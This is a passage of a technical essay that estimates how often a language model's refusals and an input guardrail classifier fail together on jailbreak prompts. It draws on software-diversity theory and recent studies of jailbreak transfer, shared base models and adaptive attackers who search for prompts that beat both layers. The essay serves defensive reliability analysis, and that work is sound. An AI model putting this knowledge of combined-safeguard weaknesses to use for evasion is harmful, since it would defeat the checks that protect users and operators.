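There are two ways around it:

- Split the 5% between the components. With 2.5% each, the limits are 10.7% and 7.3%, and the integrator can state the smaller, 7.3%, with 95% confidence.
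- Name one component before seeing either result. The joint failure rate can't exceed the classifier's true miss rate, so the classifier's 95% limit of 6.9% is enough on its own. The generator's count plays no part, so it can't add any error. But choosing the classifier *because* 25 is less than 40 doesn't count as naming it in advance.

If both components received the same 500 prompts, as in the running example, neither precaution is necessary, because *x* can't exceed either 25 or 40. If *x* were known, a 95% upper limit for the joint failure rate computed from it would be valid, and the limit computed from 25 is at least as high. The limit from 25 is therefore also valid, even though the integrator chose it after seeing both counts. The company can state an upper limit of 6.9% with 95% confidence.

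### When the bound fails

The arithmetic can't fail, but the attested rates may not apply to the finished application.

Users' attacks may come from a different population than the test prompts. For example, Prompt Guard's results on the jailbreaks collected online give a bound of 0%, but Prompt Guard and the generator both failed on 4.4% of Bengali prompts.

The model's own jailbreak rate may no longer be an upper limit on the combined rate if another layer changes the prompts the model receives. An input classifier that only blocks does not cause this problem, because the generator gets either the original prompt or nothing, but a layer that rewrites prompts or adds instructions can. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a safeguard that sends the generator several copies of each prompt with some characters changed and returns an answer from the majority. On 100 prompts tailored to this safeguard,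 Llama-2-7b-chat gave 42 harmful answers alone and 53 with the safeguard. The difference could be chance (p = 0.09), but 23 of the 53 were on prompts that the model had handled safely by itself, so its 42% rate no longer limited the combined rate.

False refusals show the effect more clearly. On 100 harmless prompts, seven safeguards tested one at a time stopped 60 different prompts between them. When connected, they stopped 83, including 23 that none had stopped alone. If the safeguards had only blocked prompts, the total would have stayed at 60.

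If an integrator adds a rewriting layer but the input classifier still reads the original prompt, the classifier's 5% miss rate still holds, and the joint failure rate is at most 5% whatever happens to the prompt afterwards. The integrator needs to drop only the rates of components whose input now differs from what they received in the test.

Finally, the real attacker may be stronger than the one in the test. With the guard classifier that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested, an integrator that promised 3% based on the genetic search would have understated the rate by a factor of six against prompts written by a language model.

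### Attackers who adapt to the pair

The bound can survive an attacker who studies the assembled system, provided the component tests were hard enough.

Suppose someone attacks the combined system with a set of harmful goals. Each success requires a prompt that gets past the classifier and jailbreaks the generator. Someone attacking only one of the two could send the same prompts and succeed on at least as many goals. So the attacker's success rate against the pair can't be higher than the best rate an equally capable attacker could achieve against either component alone. If both suppliers tested against attackers at least that capable, on the same goals, the smaller of their reported rates is still an upper limit on the pair's rate.

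The bound still applies when two red teams each adapted their attacks to a different component, even though their rates were not measured on the same *x*. Multiplying the rates is especially unsafe here because an attacker who can see both safeguards will look for prompts that defeat both.

Being "at least as capable" as the real attacker is a demanding condition. The testers need as much time and skill, and also the information that the attacker gets from the *other* component's responses. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results for Llama-2-7b-chat suggest how far a test can fall short. Their genetic search succeeded about 15% of the time when it attacked the bare model, but the prompts it found while attacking the character-changing safeguard succeeded against the bare model 42% of the time. An attestation of 15% would have reported the first search accurately but understated what the same kind of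 attacker could do.

### What the second layer is worth

With a classifier that misses 5%, the bound is 5% whether the generator fails on 8% of attacks or on 80%. One might object that this makes the generator's refusals look worthless, and a company that paid extra for good refusals could reasonably feel that the bound can't be right.

The 5% bound is probably too pessimistic as a forecast. For the joint failure rate to reach 5% in the running example, the classifier would have to miss 25 of the 40 prompts that defeat the generator and catch all of the other 460. Most pairs are likely to do better than that, although Alotaibi and Ahmed found some that did no better than their stronger layer, as a later section describes. The bound is the worst case that the two attested rates allow. Since *x* = 25 fits those rates as well as *x* = 2 does, nobody who has only the rates can promise less than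 5%. Information about the overlap can justify a lower figure, as a later section explains.

The second layer also protects the company against a wrong attestation. If the generator's supplier used weak attacks and the true jailbreak rate is 60%, the joint failure rate is still at most 5%, as long as the classifier's 5% miss rate holds for the stronger attacks. If the company knows only that one of the two attestations is right, the joint failure rate is at most 8%. With a single component, a wrong attestation would leave the company with no limit on the failure rate.

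But a 5% bound is too high for the launch decision, so the company has to find out how much the failures overlap or get a component that almost never fails.

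## Why refusals and classifiers fail on the same requests

Refusals and classifiers fail together mainly because some requests are harder for both. A prompt that has jailbroken the generator is probably atypical, and the classifier is more likely to miss atypical prompts. The product rule doesn't account for this because it uses the classifier's miss rate on attack prompts in general.

Shared conditions can also make machines fail together. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes an emergency cooling system with two similar pumps, either of which is enough on its own. If one fails to start, conditions are probably hard on all pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too, even if neither pump affects the other. If each pump fails with probability *p*, the pair fails with a probability between *p*² (independence) and *p* (no benefit from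 the second pump).

### The difficulty model

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out the theory for computer programs in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They studied *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. This method works best if the programs fail on different inputs.

For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the share of all the programs people might write for the task that would fail on *x*. Later authors call this the *difficulty* of *x*. If we pick two programs at random, separately, the chance that both fail on *x* is θ(*x*)². So for any known input the two failures are independent. But we don't know which input will come next, so we have to average over all of them:

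P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E and Var are the average and variance over inputs. The first term on the right is the product rule. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee therefore proved that failures are independent only if difficulty is constant, which they thought unlikely in most applications.

For example, two coins might each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, with both coins always under the same condition and otherwise independent. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. But both land tails 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 26% of the time, slightly more than the 25% we get by multiplying their overall rates.

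A generator and a classifier do different jobs, so each needs its own difficulty. Let g(*x*) be the chance that the generator answers request *x* harmfully, and c(*x*) the chance that the classifier misses it. Suppose the two are independent on every single request, so that the chance of both failing on *x* is g(*x*) × c(*x*). The average of g is the jailbreak rate p1, and the average of c is the miss rate p2. The covariance of g and c is the average of (g − p1)(c − p2), which multiplies out to E[gc] − p1p2. Rearranging gives

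joint failure rate = E[gc] = p1p2 + Cov(g, c)

The covariance is positive if requests that are harder than average for the generator also tend to be harder than average for the classifier. The joint failure rate then exceeds the product of the two individual failure rates by the covariance.

(A generator picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. A classifier usually gives the same verdict every time. For a classifier, c(*x*) is easier to understand as Eckhardt and Lee understood θ, as the share of the classifiers a supplier might have ended up with that would miss *x*.)

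### Adding hard requests to the running example

Suppose 90% of the attack prompts are ordinary and 10% are hard, with these failure rates:

| Requests | Share | Generator fails | Classifier misses | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 2% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Hard | 10% | 62% | 41% | 25.4% |
| All | 100% | 8% | 5% | 2.6% |

In each of the first two rows, the last figure is the product of the two before it, because the failures are independent within each class. The overall rates are still 8% and 5%, so the suppliers' attestations would not change. But the joint failure rate is 0.9 × 0.02% + 0.1 × 25.4%, or about 2.6%. This is over six times the 0.4% obtained by multiplying the overall rates, and well above the company's 1% limit. In a test of 500 prompts, about 13 would get past both components instead of 2.

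With two classes, the covariance is the product of their shares and the two gaps in difficulty:

0.9 × 0.1 × (0.62 − 0.02) × (0.41 − 0.01) = 0.0216

Adding this to the product of 0.4% gives the same 2.6%. The failure correlation φ is about 0.37.

We can also reach the same result by starting from the 40 harmful answers. On average, 31 of them respond to hard requests, where the classifier misses 41%. Its conditional miss rate over all 40 is therefore about 32%, even though its attested miss rate is 5%.

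These class rates are invented, so 2.6% isn't a forecast for any real pair. Difficulty could also vary within the hard class. If the same requests were hardest for both components, the joint rate would be higher than 2.6%.

Improving both components may barely reduce their joint failure rate. Suppose both suppliers eliminate all failures on ordinary requests. The attested rates fall to 6.2% and 4.1%, and their product falls from 0.40% to 0.25%. But the joint failure rate falls only from 2.56% to 2.54%, which is now ten times the product. Littlewood raises the same concern about hardware. Engineers there use a *β-factor*, the chance that when one channel fails, a common cause has made the others fail too. He cites hardware data with values from 0.07 to 0.4. Littlewood points out that the factor could rise as individual channels improve, if the improvements don't reach the common causes, although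 engineers often treat it as fixed.

Low failure rates are not evidence that failures are independent. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which a randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two such programs would fail together on about 0.003% of inputs. In the example they fail together on 0.37%, because almost all the failures come from a few difficult inputs.

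### Layers that find different requests hard

The covariance can also be negative. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs developed by deliberately different methods. If inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the two programs can fail together less often than the product rule predicts.

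Suppose the generator still fails on 62% of its hardest tenth of requests and 2% of the rest, and the classifier still misses 41% of its hardest tenth and 1% of the rest. But now the two hardest tenths have no requests in common. The joint failure rate is

0.8 × (2% × 1%) + 0.1 × (62% × 1%) + 0.1 × (2% × 41%) = 0.16%

If none of the requests that are hard for the generator are also hard for the classifier, the joint rate is 0.16%, less than half the 0.4% product of the same attested rates of 8% and 5%. The joint rate rises linearly with the overlap, reaching 2.6% when all of them are hard for both. It reaches the company's 1% limit when the overlap is 35%.

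So the integrator should look for a classifier that is strong where the generator is weak. Littlewood and colleagues similarly advise software managers whose first development method is best for one class of inputs to choose a second that is equally good on average but best for another class. They explain that this advice is hard to follow because managers seldom know the strengths of each method, and what they do know is usually about how often people make mistakes, not how often those mistakes cause failures in use.

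An integrator is in a somewhat better position, since it can run a finished classifier on the attacks that defeat the generator. But a classifier that fails independently of the generator can still be the worse choice if it misses many more attacks overall. In the example with shared hard requests, the classifier has a conditional miss rate of 32%. An independent classifier that missed 35% of all attacks would also miss 35% of the attacks that defeat the generator, so it would do worse.

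Layers may not fail independently even when they look at different things, for example when one checks the answer instead of the request. Nuclear engineers have used a similar approach, with one channel that shuts down a reactor based on temperature readings and another based on pressure readings. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Design Diversity*, consider this a good way to pursue reliability, but they expect the failures to remain positively correlated, because a situation that is difficult to handle from the temperature readings may also be difficult from the pressure readings. Similarly, an output classifier has an advantage when a disguised request gets a plain answer, but not when the answer is disguised in the same way.

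Negative covariance seems to be rare in the data. Littlewood and Miller computed the correlation for two sets of programs. It was positive in the set from the experiment described next and negative in the other, which Littlewood and colleagues call "rather a contrived one". An integrator shouldn't assume negative covariance without testing the model and classifier together.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

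Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reports the classic test of independence. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each of the 27 programs had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that the screening wouldn't filter out common mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program.

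Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code blog, 2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs.

The programs' failures were strongly dependent overall, but the dependence varied widely between pairs, from almost none to the maximum possible. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. The product rule predicts 0.3 joint failures for this pair, but there were 323, the most that the two programs' failure counts allow, as in the worst case of the dependence-free bound. Programs 3 and 12, also from different universities, failed together once, which is almost exactly what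 independence predicts.

Programs could fail on the same inputs without containing identical mistakes. Two programmers forgot one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. One program failed 231 times as a result and the other 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The students had also named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation.

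The result annoyed supporters of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and some of his former students. Knight and Leveson's 1990 paper *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes their objections at length. The critics said the task was small, the testing inadequate and the programming process casual, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They pointed to a UCLA study of six programs, in which the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical.

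Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't measure how often programs fail on the same input, and that they had found no evidence that the UCLA group tested independence. They also cited a NASA experiment that John Kelly, one of the critics, had worked on. Its 20 programs were developed by a method closely related to UCLA's, and its results were also inconsistent with independent failures.

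I would side with Knight and Leveson on the main point.

The critics were right that we can't infer from one small student project what every development process would produce, and Knight and Leveson had already limited their conclusion to the program they tested. But the claim that a stricter process would restore independence also needed testing, and the NASA experiment found evidence against it.

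Redundancy still reduced failures in the experiment. Knight and Leveson report an average failure rate of 0.07% for single programs and 0.004% for majority votes among three.

AI-written programs have the same problem. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written in three programming languages by coding agents from several companies. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, while independent failures would have produced about 115 such inputs. Many of the programs computed the wrong circle in the same two parts of the task. There were 158 pairs of programs by different agents in which both programs failed at least once. In 87 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

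*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models on 224 programming problems. Majority votes among three programs improved reliability by only 43% as much as they would have if the programs had failed independently. Mixing models helped, but the failures were still not independent.

These experiments all tested programs, and the failures of a model and its guardrail classifier could be more or less dependent than the programs' failures were. Still, separate development, even by different companies, is weak evidence that the two fail independently.

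### What can make a request hard for both

Several features of language models and their training could make the same requests hard both for the model to refuse and for the classifier to flag. The explanations here are inferences from how suppliers build these components, and their importance will differ between pairs of model and classifier.

Refusal training and classifier training may both carry over poorly to rare languages, because suppliers have far more safety examples in English than in most other languages. Codes and unusual spellings can have the same effect. The dangerous requests are those that the generator understands well enough to answer, but that it doesn't refuse and the classifier doesn't flag. For example, in the survey by Wang and colleagues, WildGuard missed every Bengali prompt that the generator answered harmfully. A request that neither component can interpret isn't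 very dangerous, because the generator can't give a useful answer to it. A more capable generator could therefore make the problem worse, if it learns to interpret more disguised requests while the classifier stays the same.

The two suppliers may also have used the same safety data. Both can download the same public collections of attack prompts, and both may use the same language model to write or label further examples. If those collections lack a type of attack, or the labelling model wrongly marks it as harmless, both components can learn the same blind spot without the companies ever having been in contact. Training on familiar public attacks also mostly improves performance on ordinary requests, which, as the example showed, can lower both attested rates while leaving the joint rate almost unchanged. (A shared base model is another possible cause, and the next section deals with it.)

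The suppliers' definitions of harm can overlap in the same way. Suppose the company forbids a kind of financial advice that both suppliers consider acceptable, and 2% of the attack prompts ask for it. If the generator answers all of these prompts and the classifier allows them, the joint failure rate is at least 2%. Neither attestation would count them as failures, since both components worked as their suppliers intended. Ron and colleagues found a milder version of this in their programs, where some failures came from an ambiguity in the specification that all the agents had received.

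Some features, such as the elaborate role-play and the bland paraphrase described earlier, may each defeat only one of the two components, which would lower the covariance between their failures. Whether the covariance is positive overall depends on how common each kind of request is, which attackers can influence.

### Attackers change the correlation

Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs arrive at random from one fixed distribution. That is reasonable for radar readings, which don't depend on whether a program got the last one wrong. But an attacker can notice which requests work and send more of them.

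This changes the correlation even if both components stay exactly the same. In the running example, the effect of changing the share of hard requests is:

| Share of hard requests | Jailbreak rate | Miss rate | Product | Joint failure rate | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 1% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0 |
| 1% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 0.04% | 0.27% | 0.13 |
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 0.4% | 2.6% | 0.37 |
| 50% | 32% | 21% | 6.7% | 12.7% | 0.32 |
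| 100% | 62% | 41% | 25.4% | 25.4% | 0 |

If all the requests are hard, φ is zero and the product rule is exact, but a quarter of attacks succeed. So a low correlation doesn't mean the pair is safe, and an integrator can't simply apply a φ measured on one mix of attacks to another. The attested rates also change with the mix, so an integrator that corrected the product rule using φ = 0.37 but kept the rates of 8% and 5% would still predict 2.6% when the real figure was 25.4%.

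Repeated attempts make the difference larger. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten requests is about 23% for the original mix and about 95% for hard requests.

An attacker can also search within the hard class, adjusting a request until it gets past both the generator and the classifier, and can then reuse or share any version that works. Those versions could succeed close to 100% of the time, and no average over a fixed test set would predict that rate. The model doesn't account for this search because it treats the two failures as independent among hard requests.

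Layers with different weaknesses offer some protection against this. In the example where the two hard classes didn't overlap, an attacker who can only choose between classes succeeds at most 0.82% of the time (2% × 41%), compared with 25.4% when the classes are the same. This benefit is much bigger than under the original mix. But attackers can combine disguises, and a request with one disguise that is hard for the generator and another that is hard for the classifier might be hard for both. An integrator that relies on the layers having different weaknesses should therefore test such combinations.

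## Classifiers built from the generator's own base model

Developers build many guardrail classifiers by retraining a language model to answer "safe" or "unsafe". They usually start from a *base model*, which has learned from a very large amount of text (pretraining). If the generator came from the same base model, both may have trouble with the same requests, in addition to the shared causes of failure in the previous section.

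### Degrees of sharing

A classifier can have more or less in common with the generator. Roughly from most to least:

- *The generator as its own judge.* The application calls the same model again and asks whether the request or the answer is harmful. Only the instructions differ.
- *A probe on the generator.* The probe has a few weights of its own but gets all its information about the text from the generator's activations, the numbers the generator computes while processing it.
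- *A classifier fine-tuned from the generator's base.* Both models start with the same weights, and then training for different jobs changes them.
- *A classifier from the same developer or family.* The two may share a tokenizer and much of their pretraining data, but they come from separate pretraining runs.
- *An unrelated detector.* It has a different developer and a different base, though it may have learned from the same public safety data.

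### Where current guard models come from

Developers often name a classifier's base model in their documentation. The lineages below come from Meta's model card *Llama Guard 4 12B*, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, the hosting service OpenRouter's listing *NVIDIA* (2026), Astroware's *Halo4B-guard-alpha*, and Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

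| Guard model | Its developer | Built from | Developer of the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | Llama 4 Scout | Meta |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120b and 20b) | OpenAI | gpt-oss | OpenAI |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | NVIDIA | Gemma 3 4B | Google |
| Halo4B-guard-alpha | Astroware | Qwen3Guard-4B | Alibaba |
| Classifier guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic |

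A guard from a different developer can still share the generator's base model. This happens when an integrator runs a generator based on Gemma 3 4B and buys its guard from NVIDIA. Astroware built its classifier from Qwen3Guard, so the classifier may have inherited weaknesses from both that guard and the Qwen model underneath.

Pairing a generator with a closely related guard model is common, and suppliers recommend it. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes Llama Guard 4 as designed to work with the Llama 4 models, including Scout.

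### What a classifier inherits and what training changes

Llama Guard 4 began with only part of Scout's weights, so the two models share less than the table suggests. Scout is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which many layers contain one sub-network that processes all text and sixteen more that each process only some of it. Meta kept the sub-network that processes all text, deleted the other sixteen, and trained the result as a classifier without further pretraining.

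It did keep Scout's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into the pieces a model processes. If an odd spelling breaks a dangerous word into uninformative pieces, both models get the same uninformative pieces. It probably kept much of Scout's way of representing text as well, including any gaps left by the pretraining data. Meta warns that the classifier's common-sense judgments, multilingual abilities and policy coverage might be limited by that data. In Meta's own tests on model answers, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of harmful answers in English but only 43% in seven other languages. (It also raised fewer false alarms in those languages, 3% against 11%, so a different threshold might close part of the gap.)

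Generators can have a similar gap. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded answers that a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave to harmful requests. It marked 8 of 315 answers unsafe in English and 133 of 315 in Swahili. But we can't conclude that a shared base causes joint failures in Swahili, because Swahili is scarce in most pretraining data and a classifier with an unrelated base might do just as badly.

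Fine-tuning can fill some of the gaps. Meta added multilingual examples, some written by expert annotators and others translated from English. Fine-tuning can also give the classifier a different definition of harm from the generator's, and gpt-oss-safeguard applies whatever policy the integrator writes. But according to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the company used no additional biological or cybersecurity data to train it, so its knowledge of those subjects presumably comes from gpt-oss.

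The classifier can also keep some of the generator's behavior. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, a few guard models responded to some attacks by writing the harmful text instead of giving a verdict.

The effect of a shared base probably depends on why the generator failed. Sometimes a disguised request succeeds because the model doesn't represent it as harmful, and a classifier with the same representations may then miss it too. At other times the model represents the request as harmful but answers anyway, perhaps because the prompt got it to play a role. A classifier from the same base could catch that request easily, since it only has to flag the harm. So a shared base could produce many joint failures under one kind of attack and hardly any under another.

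### Models from the same pretraining run

The closest experiment so far tested chat models, without any classifiers. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, used 75 base models from a public collection, which came from three separate pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets. They gave every base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 chat models with a billion parameters each.

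They then collected 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. For each pair of models, they measured how closely the rates of non-refusal matched from prompt to prompt, after correcting for the noise of having only 20 answers per prompt. They also counted how often a prompt that "reliably" broke one model, meaning at least nine times in ten, reliably broke the other.

| What the two models share | Correlation of non-refusal rates | Reliable jailbreaks that carry over |
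|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same pretraining data, separate runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Sharing a pretraining run made a large difference, while sharing only the data made very little. If this holds for larger models, an integrator should care much more about a shared base model than a shared model family. Models of different sizes in one family usually come from separate pretraining runs, so their weaknesses might overlap only slightly more than those of unrelated models.

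General difficulty could also explain such overlap, since some prompts defeat nearly every model. Chang and colleagues could partly control for this because 1,212 of their prompts combined a limited set of harmful requests with a limited set of jailbreak templates. They estimated how strong each template was and how hard each request was to refuse, then subtracted both effects. The gap between models from the same run and models that shared only the data grew from 0.210 to 0.525, so models from the same run share weaknesses that general difficulty doesn't explain.

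The experiment probably overstates the effect of a shared base on a generator and its classifier. Both models in each pair learned the same task from the same safety examples, whereas a generator and its classifier learn different tasks, usually from different examples. The common safety training may also partly explain why even unrelated models correlated at 0.779.

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, varied the fine-tuning more and still found that jailbreaks transferred better to a fine-tuned model when they were discovered on its own pretrained source than on unrelated models. Their fine-tuned models were also generators, though, rather than classifiers.

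### Similar representations and shared jailbreaks

A shared base model may matter mainly because it makes two models represent text similarly. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) measured that similarity directly across 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

They gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its internal representation of each. For every prompt, they found the 100 others that the model represented most similarly. Two models counted as similar if they shared many of these neighbours. Because the prompts were harmless, the measure didn't depend on when the models refused.

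Angell and colleagues then tested all the models on 10,329 jailbreak prompts and measured how well a prompt's strength against one model predicted its success against another. Across the 380 ordered pairs of models, the prediction was never poor when the two models were highly similar. But some dissimilar pairs also shared many jailbreaks, so low similarity is weak evidence that two models have different vulnerabilities. The relationship between similarity and predictive accuracy was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

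This was only a correlation, but Angell and colleagues also changed the similarity experimentally. They trained one model to imitate the answers that a model from a different family gave to harmless prompts. The trained model's representations and its vulnerability to jailbreaks both became more similar to the other model's. A classifier trained on the generator's answers might therefore acquire some of the generator's weaknesses even if the two have different base models, although the study did not test this with a classifier.

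### Correlated errors on ordinary questions

Related models also tend to make the same mistakes on tasks unrelated to safety. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used three datasets: answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, and 20 models' ratings of 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description.

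For the multiple-choice questions, Kim and colleagues counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, the models agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choices. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choices. For the résumés, Kim and colleagues correlated the differences between the models' ratings and human ones.

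On the Hugging Face data, having the same developer was associated with about 7 points more agreement, and having the same architecture with about 8. Architecture is a looser category than base model, since developers can train the same design separately. Models of similar size also agreed more. On Helm, having the same developer was associated with only about 2 points more agreement, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy was associated with about 5. Replacing a classifier with an equally capable one from another company may therefore add less diversity than hoped.

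The integrator can't use any of these percentages as a failure correlation in the running example. They measure how often two models make the *same* mistake when both are wrong, but the integrator needs to know how often both are wrong. If the only verdicts are "safe" and "unsafe", two classifiers that both miss a harmful request must have given the same wrong answer, so the measure would always be 100%.

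Kim and colleagues also studied models that grade other models, which is relevant when the generator acts as its own judge. The graders overrated models that were less accurate than they were, especially related models, because they marked a wrong answer as correct if they would have given the same one. A supplier that used a model related to the generator to grade its jailbreak test might likewise have attested to a jailbreak rate that is too low. The integrator should ask which model graded the test.

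### Close relatives can still complement each other

Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 worked well with an external classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, even though a probe on the generator seems like the classifier most likely to share the generator's weaknesses. They scored about 7,000 exchanges from human attempts to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than a smaller external classifier's scores did. Averaging the probe's and the Haiku classifier's scores stopped more attacks than using either classifier alone or combining the two external classifiers.

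The result is encouraging for probes, but the integrator can't get *x* from it. The correlation measures how similarly the classifiers ranked all the exchanges, not how often they missed the same ones. It also doesn't show whether the probe missed the prompts that Sonnet 4 answered harmfully. The two external classifiers may also have been unusually alike, since Anthropic trained both as text classifiers on the same kind of data.

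The full system combined a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a classifier built from Haiku 4.5. Although all its parts came from one developer, about 1,700 hours of attacks uncovered only one serious vulnerability.

Wang and colleagues also repeated their tests with Vicuna-13b, an older and less well aligned model. The guardrails that read the generator's internals became less effective, while GuardReasoner, a separate guard model, remained about as good as before. If an integrator switches to a generator with weaker safety training, a probe may get worse too.

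### The small gain from changing families

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested whether it helps to choose a checker from a different family. They had 15 open models from five families judge whether fixed claims were true, and recorded how often two models both accepted a false one. They read each model's verdict from its output and also from probes on its activations. For one type of probe, these were the averages:

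| Pair | Error correlation | False claims both accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |

With another type of probe, the correlation was lower for pairs from different families than for pairs from the same family (0.35 versus 0.42), but the share of false claims that both accepted was slightly higher (8.9% versus 8.4%). This was partly because two of the families had only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average. Without them, the share was 8.4% for both kinds of pair. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so family is a poor predictor of the share for any particular pair.

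The gain was small because the models made many errors, often around 20%. With error rates that high, two models would accept many of the same false claims even if their errors were independent. An integrator with lower error rates could gain more. With the running example's rates of 8% and 5%, the identity for φ gives:

- φ = 0.36: 0.4% + 0.36 × 5.9% ≈ 2.5%
- φ = 0.26: 0.4% + 0.26 × 5.9% ≈ 1.9%

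That removes about a quarter of the joint failures, but the rate is still nearly twice the company's 1% limit. The gain also disappears if the classifier from the other family misses 8% of attacks instead of 5%, because the joint rate is then about 2.5% again. (These correlations come from judging facts, so they only illustrate the trade-off.)

Probes didn't make errors more independent in Gorbett and colleagues' study. When they matched how often the probes and the text outputs accepted claims, the probes' errors were at least as correlated, at 0.28 against 0.25 for the text outputs. This is compatible with the Anthropic result because Gorbett and colleagues compared probes with other probes, while Cunningham and colleagues combined a probe with a classifier that reads text. Mixing methods may help more than replacing one model with another of the same kind.

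### Using a shared weakness as an alarm

If a small model tends to fail on the same prompts as the generator, its failures can serve as a warning. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, proposed a safeguard that works this way:

1. A very small "draft" model writes 20 answers to the user's request.
2. A guard model checks each draft answer.
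3. If it flags more than 15% of them, the application blocks the request, and the generator never receives it.

A jailbreak can be detected even if it works on the draft model only some of the time. On harmless requests, the draft model almost never wrote anything the guard classified as unsafe, so a few unsafe drafts were enough to make a request suspicious.

With Llama Guard 2 as the guard, the best version reduced the miss rate by an average of 32.4% compared with checking only the request, and by 17.4% compared with checking the generator's actual answer. It let through 98% of the harmless requests. Compared with checking only the request, the reduction was 57% for one type of automated attack but about 8% for another.

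The draft models had 125 to 135 million parameters and came from different model families than the generators, so the warning doesn't depend on sharing the generator's base model. A shared base might improve it, though, because a draft model is useful when it fails on the same prompts as the generator. This overlap is also a reason to doubt a classifier built from the generator's base. Cai and colleagues didn't test whether a shared base improves the warning, and their system still relies on an ordinary guard to recognise the harmful drafts.

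They argue that differences in vocabulary would make it hard to write a prompt that fools the generator but leaves the draft model's answers harmless. An integrator should want that claim tested by attackers who know about the draft model.

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to vary only whether the guard and the generator share a base model. Comparing products can't isolate the effect, because Llama Guard and an unrelated guard also differ in size, training data and definition of harm.

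A suitable experiment would start with two base models of the same size from separate pretraining runs. Researchers would build a generator and an input classifier from each, using the same safety training for both generators and the same classification data for both classifiers. They would set both classifiers to block the same share of harmless requests, send the same attack prompts to all four models, and count the prompts that both get past the classifier and jailbreak the generator in each of the four possible pairs.

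Sharing a base would increase the joint failure rate by this amount on average:

½ × (rate for AA + rate for BB − rate for AB − rate for BA)

In each pair's label, the first letter is the generator's base model and the second is the classifier's. If the same-base pairs failed together on 2.6% and 2.4% of prompts and the mixed pairs on 2.1% and 1.9%, sharing a base model would raise the joint failure rate by 0.5 percentage points on average.

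This design also deals with general difficulty. In the notation of the previous section, the formula equals

½ × E[(g_A − g_B)(c_A − c_B)]

A prompt that is equally hard for both generators, or for both classifiers, contributes nothing to the result. The result is positive only if classifier A tends to do worse than classifier B on the same prompts where generator A does worse than generator B. A correlation is hard to interpret without a comparison like this. Alotaibi and Ahmed found correlations of up to 0.646 between safeguards, but no pair clearly exceeded the correlation that two runs of the same attack on an undefended model would give.

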